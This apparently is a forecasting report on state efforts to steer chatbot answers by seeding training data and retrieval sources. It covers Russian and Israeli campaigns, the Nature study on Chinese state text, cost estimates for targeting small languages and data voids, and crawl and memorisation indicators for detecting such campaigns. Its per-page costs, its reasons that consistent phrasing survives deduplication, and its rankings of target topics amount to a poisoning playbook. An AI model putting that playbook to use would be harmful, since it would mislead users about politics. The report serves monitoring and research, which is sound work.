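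Some contractors try to measure results, as Parscale's technical partner did with its simulated AI platform. Such a platform gives quick feedback on which pages a chatbot retrieves, which is another reason for contractors to target retrieval rather than training data. But it doesn't show whether the chatbot's users change their minds.

Forecasters need separate probabilities for whether a government will pay to target training data and whether the work will succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government has an 80% chance of paying for the work, and that the work, if funded, has a 5% chance of measurably changing a major model. The chance of both is 4%. A newly published contract would raise the first probability to nearly 100% but might leave the second at 5%, for a combined chance of about 5%. Proof that an earlier campaign failed should lower the second probability but might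 hardly affect the first, because the officials who approve the next contract may never see the proof or may have reasons to ignore it.

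## Which governments, languages and topics are most likely

The governments whose text already influences language models most may have the least reason to pay for more influence. China's censors and party newspapers affect what models write in Chinese, though no one planned it. Israel has no such control over English text, so it hired contractors. Forecasting which country comes next therefore requires estimating how much influence a government already has, how much more it could gain, and how likely outsiders are to find out.

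### What the *Nature* study found

Waight and colleagues provide the best evidence on existing influence. In five of their six studies, they trace Chinese state text from the web into training data and then into chatbots' answers. In the sixth, they look for the same pattern in other countries.

In CulturaX, 3.1 million documents (1.64% of its Chinese text) contain long stretches of wording from a set of about 530,000 scripted newspaper articles and about 199,000 articles from the Communist Party's study app. Pages about football and the weather match at roughly that rate, but pages that mention political leaders and institutions match at 3.3% to 24%. State text has 12 times as many matches as Chinese Wikipedia when both are matched by wording. This is a fairer comparison than the widely quoted figure of 41 times, which counts only pages on Wikipedia's own domain, not copies elsewhere.

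The team then tested whether five commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic had memorised state text. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of such text and gave the models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The models had probably trained on this wording, though not necessarily on government sites. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), co-author Brandon Stewart describes how state phrases pass through newspapers, apps and reposts until they look like ordinary web text.

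Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes answers by giving extra pretraining to Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter Meta model that had seen very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted articles, another on unscripted state-controlled news on similar subjects, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers about China were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time, though this figure doesn't measure how much more favourable they were. The other two corpora had weaker effects in the same direction. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model denied that China was an autocracy, while the version trained on as many ordinary web pages still called it one.

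One of *Nature*'s referees objected that a small model trained almost entirely on state text is weak evidence about commercial training, where such text is a small part of a varied corpus. The team agreed that the experiment only suggests a mechanism, but replied that state text makes up a large share of Chinese web text about political institutions, and that they had post-trained the model after training it on the articles. The paper also warns that what models learn last influences them most. The 6,400 articles are therefore a poor estimate of how much text a government would need to change a commercial chatbot.

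The next two studies compared commercial models' answers in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, translated to hide the language of the question. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On other subjects the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. When language models judged the answers about China, the percentage was higher for larger models, at 88.2% for Claude Opus and 68.8% for the smaller Claude Sonnet. Questions in Chinese also tended to draw more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea. The pattern held for questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the party.

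The final study covered 37 language-exclusive countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. Researchers asked four models about 134 questions on each country's politics, in English and in the national language. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its national language favoured the government compared with the answers in English. The pattern held with other measures of press freedom and with Spanish as the comparison language. It mostly disappeared for questions about the United States or China, which is evidence against the idea that models are simply more polite in some languages. It was also much weaker for questions about individual leaders.

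The cross-national result is a correlation, and only ten of the 37 countries fall into the two least free groups. Those ten, which include Vietnam and Turkmenistan, differ from free countries such as Sweden and Estonia in many ways besides press freedom. Some of the gap may also arise because newspapers in free countries criticise the government in the local language and some models pick up the criticism.

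The models in the paper are old, but the pattern persists in newer ones, including GPT-5.5, according to Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the same team. Unlike the original study, the rerun on newer models leaves out questions that a model refused to answer. According to *Cross-National Audit*, a page on the paper's companion website, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%, so DeepSeek's result depends on a much narrower set of questions.

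The researchers acknowledge that none of this shows intent, although they write in *Good Authority* that there is every reason to expect governments to try. The *Nature* paper should therefore make a forecaster more confident that state text can change models' answers, but not more confident that any government is trying to do so.

### Where deliberate effort would pay most

Waight and colleagues suggest that an institution influences models most when it produces a critical mass of text on a subject, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is exclusive to its country and scarce in training data.

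Consistent phrasing can survive deduplication, because when developers remove near-copies, they mainly remove documents that resemble each other as a whole. A standard description of a border can remain in thousands of articles that otherwise differ, and party newspapers routinely publish such articles.

The team tested language exclusivity on childhood vaccine schedules, which health ministries publish in standard wording. They asked three models when children should receive each dose, using the main languages of 59 countries. In every language, the most common answer was the American schedule. For countries whose schedule differs from the American one, GPT-4o gave the national answer an estimated 8% of the time where 60% of the language's speakers live in the country, and almost 17% where 98% do. The test was strict, because an answer counted only if it named the exact month.

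Training data in a small language is cheaper to influence because there is less competing text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus holds 2,000 independent documents about a territorial dispute in a small language and 2 million in English. A government that wants to supply half of the text on the dispute in either language has to add as many documents as the corpus already holds in that language. The table uses the earlier estimates of $13 to $105 per surviving page and the earlier numbers of chatbot users. For English, it counts only American users.

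| | Small language | English |
|---|---|---|
| Pages needed | 2,000 | 2 million |
| Cost | $26,000 to $210,000 | $26 million to $210 million |
| Chatbot users | 800,000 | 130 million |
| Cost per user | $0.03 to $0.26 | $0.20 to $1.62 |

Targeting English costs about six times as much per user in this example, and the total would exceed any known budget for chatbot work. But English is the more tempting target because it reaches the legislators, journalists and investors whose opinions many governments value most. Changes to English text may also affect people who never use English. The American vaccine schedule turned up in every language, probably because English dominates the corpora, so a change in English text could spread more widely than one in Armenian. However, false beliefs carried over only partly between languages in Churina and colleagues' experiments.

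The best topics for a government to target are data voids, where little independent writing exists. The 24% match rate for party plenums is so high partly because independent writers have little access to those meetings. For foreign audiences, the equivalent might be an obscure border incident, a minor official or a disputed monument.

Targeting training data suits subjects that stay in dispute for decades, such as borders, wartime history, the treatment of minorities and the legitimacy of a ruling party. Election rumours lose most of their value after the vote, so they are better suited to targeting what a model retrieves when it answers. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) lists rumours that Armenia's government was allowing a Turkish military base, abandoning recognition of the Armenian Genocide and resettling refugees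 from the Middle East.

### What different regimes can do and what they need

| Type of government | Capacity | Motive | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large autocracies with free-to-read state media, such as China and Russia | Very large, coordinated output | Opinion abroad as well as at home | Sanctions, blocklists and distrust abroad |
| Small autocracies with their own language, such as Turkmenistan and Tajikistan | Control of most local text, though there is little of it | Keeping foreign chatbots from undermining censorship | Few users and small budgets |
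| Democracies in conflict, such as Israel | Money and access to Western contractors | Support from foreign voters and legislators | A critical press at home and disclosure laws |

Waight and colleagues argue that authoritarian governments are especially well placed to influence training data. These governments can make many outlets repeat one message, and state funding spares those outlets the financial pressure that pushes private newspapers towards paywalls.

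A government's capacity to influence training data is a poor guide to whether it will start a dedicated programme. Turkmenistan would gain little by paying for more text in Turkmen, because its government already controls most of what exists and models' answers in that language already favour it. It lacks favourable text in English, but there it cannot censor what others write, and the little it could produce would be a tiny share of the total. This applies less to China, which can afford to compete abroad.

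Israel is in the opposite position. Hebrew is one of the 37 exclusive languages, but the arguments Israel most wants to win are in English, and it cannot order American newspapers to print its scripts. It has to buy web pages from contractors, who prefer to target retrieval, so the next contract from a democracy will probably mention chatbots or search. A plan that mentions training data is more likely to come from a government that already produces text in bulk or runs a national corpus.

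### Whether the known cases are just the exposed ones

Israel and Russia may appear most often in the public record because their work is easier to discover. Israel hired an American firm, which had to register under FARA. Documents from Russia's Social Design Agency (SDA) became public in 2024 and 2026, and JAMnews' *Leak reveals secret documents on Russia’s hybrid attacks against Armenia* reports that hackers appear to have obtained the latest set. Most other propaganda agencies have had no comparable leak of internal files.

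Even the record of Israel's influence operations is incomplete. Citizen Lab (2025), a research group at the University of Toronto, judged that an unidentified Israeli agency or a closely supervised subcontractor was running a covert operation against Iran. It noted that relatively little is known about operations that Israel's government, military and intelligence services run directly. Detection in the United States may also be getting worse. PolitiFact reports that the Trump administration has gutted offices meant to combat foreign influence.

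The objection is sound, and it changes how much a forecaster should infer from a lack of public evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two governments each have a 20% chance of running a programme. One would hire a firm in Washington, so the public would learn of a programme 80% of the time. The other would use its own staff, and the public would learn of it 5% of the time. If neither has been found to run a programme, the probability falls to about 5% for the first government but only to about 19% for the second.

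The known cases are therefore weak evidence that democracies in conflict are more inclined to do this work than small autocracies. The argument that small autocracies have less to gain still holds, because it does not depend on which cases become public. A forecaster should nonetheless rank governments separately by how likely they are to act and by how likely they are to be found out. The second ranking matters more for the five forecast questions, because they are resolved from the public record.

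### Germany, Armenia and Russian speakers abroad

The SDA's plan includes "knowledge bases" for Germany and Armenia, which fit the three conditions very differently. German has a large web and many independent newspapers, so the language offers little advantage. The choice of Germany makes more sense politically. Liana Fix, a Germany specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a government under pressure from both Russia and the far right (Fix, in *Far-Right AfD and Russian Hybrid Campaign Pose Twin Threat for Germany’s Merz*). The far-right AfD stood to gain in state elections in 2026. Baker and Bengani point out that Russia had already spread false stories about politicians in both countries, so the SDA was probably adding a new method to campaigns it already ran.

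Armenia fits the conditions much better. Armenian is an exclusive language with little text, and Armenia was about to vote. Media.am, an Armenian site that covers the media, describes the aim as redirecting the country's foreign policy toward Russia. The cloned Wikipedia, described in a proposal dated April 2026, would have accused a leading politician of invented crimes. The proposal forecast 5,000 visitors a day within three months, so the SDA evidently wanted human readers as well as chatbots.

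However, the pages may not be in Armenian. Bloomberg found three sites that match the project's description, and UNITED24 Media's *Russia Infiltrates AI and Search Engines With Massive Fabricated News Network* reports that they held altered Russian-language copies of Wikipedia articles about Armenia. If all 50,000 pages are in Russian, comparing them with the size of Armenian Wikipedia is misleading, because they would compete with the far larger body of Russian text. Russian would still make sense for the operators, because it is cheaper for a Moscow agency to produce and many Armenians read it. Russia also works to keep the language in use in Armenia. DFRLab's *From Chisinau to Yerevan* (2026) describes a Russian organisation, Evrazia, that supports eleven Russian-language centres in Yerevan.

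Accounts of the leak need checking against the plan itself. JAMnews reports 50,000 websites, but the plan refers to 50,000 pages. osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections* reports that staff would edit about 500 articles a month, but the translation on Khodorkovsky's blog gives a target of 100 edited articles. In that translation, the figure of 500 applies to the "training" of AI platforms, an ambiguous term.

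Millions of Russian speakers live outside Russia, and exiled journalists publish in Russian too, so the language is not exclusive to Russia. But a language with plenty of text overall can have very little on a particular subject. Latvian newspapers cover Latvian politics mostly in Latvian, so someone who asks about it in Russian gets an answer based on far fewer sources, and Russian state outlets are prominent among them. This would help explain why hostile-state sources were far more common in Russian answers about Latvia's election than in Latvian ones.

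Russian speakers abroad are among the most likely targets of further Russian campaigns. The SDA's plan includes a Russian-language outlet called "Yerevan First!", and JAMnews describes what seems to be the same site as an attempt to turn Armenian communities in Russia against Armenia's prime minister. Other countries' diasporas are similarly exposed because they often ask about one country's politics in a language whose text comes mainly from another country.

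### Likely next entrants

The table ranks governments by how likely each is to be the next one shown by a public document to target language models' answers on political matters. It leaves out Israel and Russia.

| Rank | Government | Likeliest route | Chance that the public would find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | China | Datasets and state media text | Medium, because it publishes plans but not internal orders |
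| 2 | A Gulf monarchy | Web pages in English and Arabic | High if it hires a firm in Washington |
| 3 | Taiwan | Its national training corpus | High |
| 4 | Iran | Bulk publishing by its own operators | Low |
| 5 | India | Contractors and web pages in English | Medium |
| 6 | Turkey | State media and legal pressure | Low to medium |
| 7 | Azerbaijan | Web pages about its conflict with Armenia | Low to medium |

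**China** ranks first because it already supplies datasets to foreign developers, and the only thing missing is a document that gives a political reason for doing so. The main reason for doubt is that China already gets influence without any special effort, so officials may see no need to write such a document. China is also the government most likely to settle question 2, which requires a document that names training data.

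The **Gulf monarchies** have money, and two of them, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, are on Martin and colleagues' short list of states behind covert foreign campaigns. The Emirates fund their own language models, the Falcon family, and could choose the training data directly. Arabic counts against the group, because more than 20 countries share the language and rival governments publish in it. The group ranks high partly because it contains several candidates. If three of them each had an independent 10% chance of appearing in the record, the chance of at least one appearing would be 27%.

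**Taiwan** already offers developers its national training corpus. It gives linguistic and cultural reasons, but it also has a defensive motive. In the Llama 2 experiment, scripted articles from the mainland also affected answers in other languages, most of all in traditional Chinese, the script Taiwan uses. A single official statement that the corpus is meant to counter Beijing's account of Taiwan would put Taiwan on the list.

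**Iran** would rank higher if the table measured activity alone. It has a strong motive after the 2026 war, and Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* concludes that AI almost certainly sped up its production of propaganda. OpenAI has banned accounts that used its models to write pro-Iranian articles and reword them several times. But neither example involves attempts to change what models answer, and no public document has shown an Iranian programme aimed at training data. *Russia's AI Blueprint Exposes an Authoritarian Playbook* (Siskind, 2026), written for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues that Russia, China and Iran share a playbook for corrupting Western elections. Shared methods make it plausible that Iran would copy Russia, but the leaked plan for AI platforms is Russian.

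Persian is not among the 37 exclusive languages, and the Iranian government would find it harder to dominate the Persian-language web than Turkmenistan's government would the Turkmen-language web. ASL19's *Access to Information* (2026), by a group that works on internet freedom in Iran, finds that Wikipedia and other pluralist reference sources already have an advantage in the information models use. It warns that this advantage could erode if chatbots relied more on search systems from authoritarian countries, such as those built around China's Baidu.

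In an Anti-Defamation League test, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok were far more likely to endorse antisemitic conspiracy theories in Persian than in English (Pierre, 2026, *Silicon Valley's Language Models Don't Debunk Persian Language Antisemitism, Report Says*). The test does not show that Iranian state text in the training data caused this, because weaker safety training in Persian would produce the same result.

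**India, Turkey and Azerbaijan** have the least certain ranks because we included them based on their motives and means, without any document about chatbots. A low rank is not evidence that a government has no programme.

India has an elected government, a press freedom rating in the lowest of the five groups, and a long-running conflict with Pakistan. Hindi is an exclusive language, but a large private press also covers Indian politics in English, where no government could easily dominate the text. India would more plausibly hire contractors, as Israel did.

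Turkey has an exclusive language and the same low press rating, so models probably already favour its government somewhat in Turkish. It was also among the restrictive countries that chatbots were reluctant to criticise in the Oversight Board's tests. A website traced to a Turkish address is weak evidence against the Turkish state, because the SDA designed some operations against Armenia to look as if Turkey had coordinated them, according to JAMnews. UNITED24 Media also reports that the SDA intended to run the Armenian project from Turkey.

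Azerbaijan is a similar but smaller case. More speakers of Azerbaijani probably live in Iran than in Azerbaijan, so the language is not exclusive to the country. But Azerbaijan's conflict with Armenia has left many disputes over villages, churches and borders, and little text exists about them in any language.

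## Indicators to watch and how to measure them

A programme to influence training data leaves traces in roughly the order the work happens. A government pays someone, a site appears, crawlers copy its pages, and a developer trains a model on some of them. Later traces are better evidence of effect, but early ones are better evidence of intent and give more warning time, which is the time between a signal and when the text could first reach a model's users through training.

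### Contracts, tenders and FARA filings

FARA filings are in a free online database. According to the Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions*, anyone can search their full text or download the records in bulk, but cannot set up alerts for new registrations. The department has also posted a notice on its *FARA eFile* page about a fault in the full-text search, so it is safer to download the new filings each quarter and search them locally.

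The most useful document is Exhibit B, in which an agent describes the terms of the agreement. Good search terms are "GPT", "LLM", "training data", "pretraining" and "crawl". Searching for "artificial intelligence" returns too many irrelevant results, including a piece about data centres in one of Clock Tower X's own filings. The number of filings is also a problem, since Poulson counted roughly 100 from that firm alone.

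Agents have ten days to register and 48 hours to file publicity material. They report spending only every six months and have another 30 days to file, so a payment made just after registration can stay out of the record for about seven months. Filings can also be late. An email that Clock Tower X (2026) filed has a print date of 23 April but a registry stamp of 29 May. The firm registered on 18 September 2025, ten days after the contract date that YAC News gives, but Sludge dates the hiring to August.

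Even so, the registration was a useful early warning. Pages from the firm's sites entered Common Crawl in early 2026, and models trained on them could have reached users from about July, ten months after the firm registered.

Tenders can appear even earlier, because a government publishes them before it chooses a contractor. They are on national procurement portals, and a watcher has to search in the government's own language. Most results will be false alarms, since a ministry that wants a chatbot for its own website will also ask for training data. A tender is relevant only if its description of the work mentions other people's models. A government can avoid publishing a revealing tender by adding the work to an existing advertising contract, much as Israel did through Havas.

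### Leaks and official statements

No database collects leaks, so anyone tracking them depends on journalists and on the researchers who authenticate the files. It is useful to keep a dated log that quotes each key sentence in its original language, because the classification of a document can depend on how one word, such as "training", is translated. Leaks usually come too late to serve as a warning. The Russian files, for example, reached the press up to three years after they were written.

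Official statements can come much earlier, because governments announce data plans before anyone builds the datasets. These statements appear on ministry websites and in national AI strategies and speeches. The common false alarm is a plan to preserve a language or supply local industry that isn't intended to change how models answer political questions.

The log needs a separate column for contractors' statements, because these also serve as advertising. The Quincy Institute notes that Brad Parscale's team told Axios it was "seeing success" with chatbots but declined to provide data. The remark confirms what the team was trying to do but is little evidence that it worked.

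### New reference-style sites and datasets

FARA filings list some new sites, and reporters and threat researchers find others. A site's sitemap often gives the date of every page, so a watcher can plot how many pages it publishes per day. A burst of long reports with questions as headlines, like the Hanover Institute's, is worth investigating. A new site's text takes roughly 10 to 22 months to reach users through training, so noticing the site at launch can give very early warning.

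Fake institutes often target people rather than training data. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* describes a Russian operation built around a supposed think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that its local staff, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, produced most of its original content. The operators also spread fake audio clips, one of which led Bolivia's government to deny that it was about to shut off water to La Paz. All of this makes sense as an attempt to influence journalists and voters, so anyone who counts every fake think tank as an attempt to target training data would wrongly include this one.

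New datasets are easier to monitor, because developers find most of them on a few sites such as Hugging Face. Analysts can record who published each dataset, who funded it, which languages it covers and whether any developer reports using it. But a government can give text to a developer privately, and nothing would appear on these sites or in a crawl.

### Crawler-friendly design

Anyone can open a site's robots.txt, sitemap and llms.txt in a browser. They can also request the homepage under the name of Common Crawl's crawler and compare the result with what a normal browser receives, as Search Engine Journal describes. An empty page means the crawler can't read the text. The comparison takes minutes and works from the day a site opens.

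An llms.txt file is the indicator with the most false alarms. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* requested the file from millions of randomly chosen sites, and 11.72% returned one with text in it. A plugin had generated two-thirds of the files studied, so many site owners may never have thought about language models. The files may also have little effect, since a separate study of 137,210 domains found that 97% of llms.txt files were never requested.

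An automated check can also be wrong, so someone has to open the file to confirm what it contains. About 40% of the successful responses in Common Crawl's experiment were ordinary web pages, which some sites return for any address, and another 11% were copies of robots.txt.

Blocking AI crawlers is equally ambiguous evidence of a site owner's intent. Burns warns that some hosting and security services now block these crawlers by default without the owner noticing, so a propaganda site that blocks them may still have been meant for them.

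### Page counts in Common Crawl

A watcher can count one site's pages by entering its domain in Common Crawl's index server and choosing a crawl, according to Common Crawl. DFRLab searched many sites at once with Athena, an Amazon service for searching large files. The llms.txt team paid about $0.30 for a similar query. Common Crawl finished its latest crawl on 19 November 2026 and released it four days later. Training and releasing a model adds six to twelve months, so a rising count gives useful warning.

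DFRLab's audit of April 2026 is the best example of what such a count can show. It found that archived articles from the English-language Pravda site rose from 37 to roughly 40,000 in a year. A single crawl holds around 2 billion pages, so the articles would make up 0.002% of a crawl if they were all in one, but they accumulated over several crawls.

The growth in archived pages is also a poor measure of the network's activity. According to its sitemap, the site had been adding pages since 2023, and its total grew much faster than the number archived. DFRLab thinks the crawler began collecting more pages because its rating of the domain had risen.

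DFRLab nonetheless concludes that this concentration of propaganda "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. A page count isn't enough to justify that confidence, because the effect depends on how many pages survive filtering and how much other text covers the same subjects, and DFRLab measured neither.

Several other problems affect page counts:

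- **Revisits.** Common Crawl (2026) explains that its crawler returns less and less often to pages that don't change. A site's count in one crawl can therefore fall while its total presence in the archive grows. The remedy is to count distinct addresses across all crawls.
- **Wrong domains.** Brandizzi, in *The Digital Poisoners*, searched 29.1 billion documents for 306 domains linked to the Pravda network and found almost 2 million matches from 2024. But there were also 879,992 from 2020, before the network's expansion, and two-thirds of all matches were in Ukrainian or Slovak. Both countries have established news outlets with "Pravda" in their names, and the list may have included them. By Brandizzi's own estimate, only 2.68% of the matches were hardcore propaganda.
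- **Missing competitors.** *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* found that government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in English crawls in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Much of the final jump came after 2024, when editorially independent broadcasters such as public-service channels shut out crawlers and their page counts fell several-fold. State media of all kinds fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all pages over the same period.
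- **Text elsewhere.** In Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages. A blocklist of propaganda domains missed most of the pages that supported Russian narratives, because many were on mainstream sites. A domain count would miss them too.

The second and third problems produce false alarms, while the fourth makes a campaign look smaller than it is. Counting a group of ordinary news sites alongside the suspect ones helps with the first and third, because changes in the crawler or in publishers' habits should affect the ordinary sites too.

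A better measurement is available for Pravda because DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* introduces a public dataset of the network's articles, which held more than 3.7 million at its launch and updates every hour. A team could draw 1,000 addresses from it at random and look each one up in the index. If 2% were in the index, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 0.9 percentage points. The measured rate would replace the 2% guess in the earlier cost estimate.

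### From a crawl to a model

DFRLab also ran memorisation tests on Llama 3.1 405B Base, the Meta model without post-training, to see whether state text had reached it.

| Source | In Common Crawl | In the model |
|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda site | About 40,000 articles by November 2025 | Untestable, because most are newer than the model |
| One RT article, January 2023 | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Continued almost word for word |
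| RRN, a site run by Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No trace |
| Glassbridge, a Chinese network | No text in the article pages checked, but readable press releases | No trace of the articles, but one press release continued almost word for word |

The RT article repeated a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. DFRLab thinks the model could recite the article because the archive held so many copies. The recitation is strong evidence that the model learned the text, but not that the text came from RT's site, since other sites may have carried it.

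RRN's case shows why finding a site in a crawl does not prove that a model trained on it. Meta may not have used the crawls that contained RRN's pages, or its filters may have removed them. The model may also have trained on RRN's articles, but too few times on each to reproduce it. DFRLab's test can't distinguish between these explanations.

The Glassbridge articles that DFRLab checked had been archived without their text, so counting addresses alone would have overstated how much of the network's text a model could learn. Checking a few archived pages by hand was enough to prevent this error. However, press releases on the network's domains were archived with their text, and the model continued one from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN almost word for word. That release, like the RT article, may have reached the model from another site.

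People quote the Pravda result most, but it is the least complete. The model's knowledge ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. RT's success in the test can't make up for the missing evidence, because RT is a much older site with many more links.

Watchers can search corpora that developers have already filtered, where a match is stronger evidence of training than a match in a raw crawl. Brandizzi did this with Nemotron, a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, and found 30 matching documents per million in its high-quality part but only 2 per million in its low-quality part. Brandizzi takes this as a sign that propaganda gets past quality filters, but one would expect the same result if many of the matches came from ordinary newspapers, so someone has to read the documents to tell.

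### Running a memorisation test

The test needs a comparison group and an open model that has not gone through post-training, and few large models of that kind are available. A team could take 50 articles from a state outlet from before the model's training cutoff and 50 from after it, give the model the first sentence of each, and record the longest run of words it gets exactly right. The newer articles show how much the model can predict from the outlet's style alone. If it gets 50 or more words in a row right for several of the older articles and for none of the newer ones, it has almost certainly memorized the older text.

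Stock phrases are the main cause of false alarms. A government's standard wording about a border appears in thousands of documents, so a model that completes the phrase may have learned it from critics who quoted it. Long passages from a single article make better tests.

The test is useful for checking whether an earlier rise in page counts affected the model. It can't give advance warning, because nobody can run it until the model exists.

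### Developers' threat reports

AI companies publish reports on the accounts they ban, and these sometimes include information that would otherwise come out only through a leak. The operators of the fake Latin American think tank used ChatGPT to write internal reports on wages, hiring and firing, from which OpenAI inferred that the Russian group probably controlled the think tank. A government contractor that used a company's chatbot to draft a plan for targeting training data could similarly reveal its aim to that company.

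Analysts can measure this indicator by reading each new report for the operators' stated purpose. OpenAI's reports from June, August and October 2026 describe operations aimed mainly at people, through social media comments, planted articles and fake institutes. A keyword search could easily flag one of them by mistake, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*. It covers false claims about ChatGPT and comments about data centres, which were propaganda about AI rather than attempts to influence AI models.

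Severity ratings can mislead in the same way. OpenAI rated the October operations 5 and 4 on a six-point scale where most operations score 1 or 2, but the scale measures how far a campaign spread among people.

Attribution is also often incomplete. OpenAI did not link the Russian operation to a government agency, and thought the Iranian one resembled a commercial firm working for hire. Neither attribution would be enough to resolve a forecasting question about governments. The reports also come out after the company has banned the accounts, though that may still be months before an operation's text reaches a model.

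### Training-data summaries under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, which in theory should be the best source. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the official template covers crawler names, the collection period and the top 10% of domains scraped, with a shorter list for small companies. Developers must publish the summary by the time a model goes on sale in the EU, and the Commission has been able to enforce this rule since 2 August 2026.

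The summaries reveal very little. AIAL, a research group in Dublin that grades them, had found 39 by the first week of enforcement. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had listed the websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl as a source without stating which crawls they had used, so nobody could check whether a particular page was available to the model.

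AIAL's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had reached 80 summaries by early December, with 46 models still missing one. Open projects such as Switzerland's Apertus got the best grades. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and DeepSeek-V4 got a D+ for both. The summaries are thus least informative for the chatbots most people use.

Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that the summaries have no central register and that nobody audits their contents. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Even a complete list of scraped domains would cause some false alarms, because a developer can filter out a domain's text after scraping it. But a list that included a state's obscure new website would still be much better than a page count, and a forecaster should check whether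 enforcement produces one.

### What silence is worth

| Indicator | Warning time | Value of finding nothing | Can a careful government hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARA filings | About 10 months | Moderate for governments that hire American firms, almost none for others | Yes, by using its own staff or firms abroad |
| Tenders | Perhaps a year or more | Low | Yes, with vague wording |
| Leaks | Usually none | Almost none | Mostly, unless an insider or hacker intervenes |
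| Official statements | Sometimes more than a year | Low | Yes |
| New sites and datasets | 10 to 22 months for a new site | Low, because a watcher checks only what others have found | It can hide who owns a site, but not the text |
| Crawler-friendly design | As for new sites | Almost none | Yes, by using ordinary settings |
| Page counts | 6 to 12 months | High for one known domain, low for a whole campaign | Only by placing text on other people's sites |
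| Memorisation tests | None | Low | Partly, by varying the wording |
| Threat reports | None to several months | Low | Yes, by running open models on its own computers |
| EU summaries | None | None at present | It has no need to, because developers leave out the detail |

If several Common Crawl releases contain no pages from a known site, that site has probably contributed nothing directly to models built on that archive. This is the most informative negative result in the table, though it doesn't cover developers that run their own crawlers.

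A government that uses its own staff avoids filings, tenders and talkative contractors, so finding nothing in those three places is not three independent pieces of evidence that it isn't targeting training data. The text itself is harder to hide unless the government gives it directly to a developer, because crawlers can copy only what is public.

### A quarterly watch list

One person could do the following in about five days each quarter. The times are rough estimates.

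| Task | What to record | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Search new FARA contracts for terms about models and training | The exact wording, the client, the amount and the dates | 1 |
| Check tenders and data plans from the likeliest governments, starting with China, the Gulf monarchies and Taiwan | Any stated aim, in the original language | 1.5 |
| Count pages in Common Crawl for about 50 suspect domains and 50 ordinary news sites | Distinct addresses, link rank and a few pages read by hand | 0.5 |
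| Search one newly released, filtered corpus for the same domains | Matches, with a sample read by hand | 1 |
| Run a memorisation test, if a suitable new model is out | Results for older and newer articles | 0.5 |
| Read new threat reports and AIAL's list | Stated purposes, and any summary that names domains or crawls | 0.5 |

Two of Common Crawl's datasets make the third task easier. *Introducing the Host Index* (2025) describes a table with one row per site per crawl, and *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs September, October, and November 2026* provides the latest data on links. A domain's rank is worth tracking because the crawler tends to take more pages from it after the rank rises.

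The team should add domains to the list but never remove any, because dropping quiet sites while adding newly exposed ones will raise the average count even if nothing has changed.

If the team has only one day, it should spend it on contracts and data plans, because they can settle the first two forecast questions. Collecting more archived pages would not show why somebody published them.

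## Turning the evidence into dated probabilities

Israel's contract with Clock Tower X has already settled the simplest version of question 1, whether any state pays to change chatbots' answers, but everything else is open. The probabilities below are judgements for this forecast, not published estimates. They start from historical rates where these exist and explicit guesses otherwise.

| Question | End of 2027 | Its own deadline, if later | End of 2030 |
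|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A document shows that a state other than Israel or Russia has paid for political content | 58% | | 90% |
| 2. A document names training data as a target of political content | 28% | | 60% |
| 3. Public evidence shows that at least 3 states have targeted model answers | 67% | 87% | 95% |
| At least 5 states | 16% | 41% | 79% |
| At least 10 states | Under 1% | 4% | 20% |
| 4. Records show that one state spent more than $10 million on political content in a year | 4% | | 18% |
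| 5. A study traces a change in a major model to one state's programme | Under 1% | 3% | 12% |

For question 4, the 2027 figure covers spending during that year, and the 2030 figure covers spending in any single year from 2027 to 2030, with six months allowed for filings. The numbers are exact only so that readers can follow the arithmetic and score the forecasts later. The same evidence could support 50% or 65% on question 1.

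### Question 1, step by step

Past information operations suggest two rates at which new states enter the public record: 1.0 a year, from foreign influence campaigns, and 2.6 a year, from government teams on social media. Question 1 also requires proof of payment. Of the two states in the chatbot record, only Israel entered it with a contract, so it seems reasonable to halve both rates, to 0.5 and 1.3. The question runs for 1.07 years from 5 December 2026. If cases arrive independently at a steady rate r, the chance of at least one in t years is:

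P = 1 − e^(−r × t)

This gives 41% at the slower rate and 75% at the faster one.

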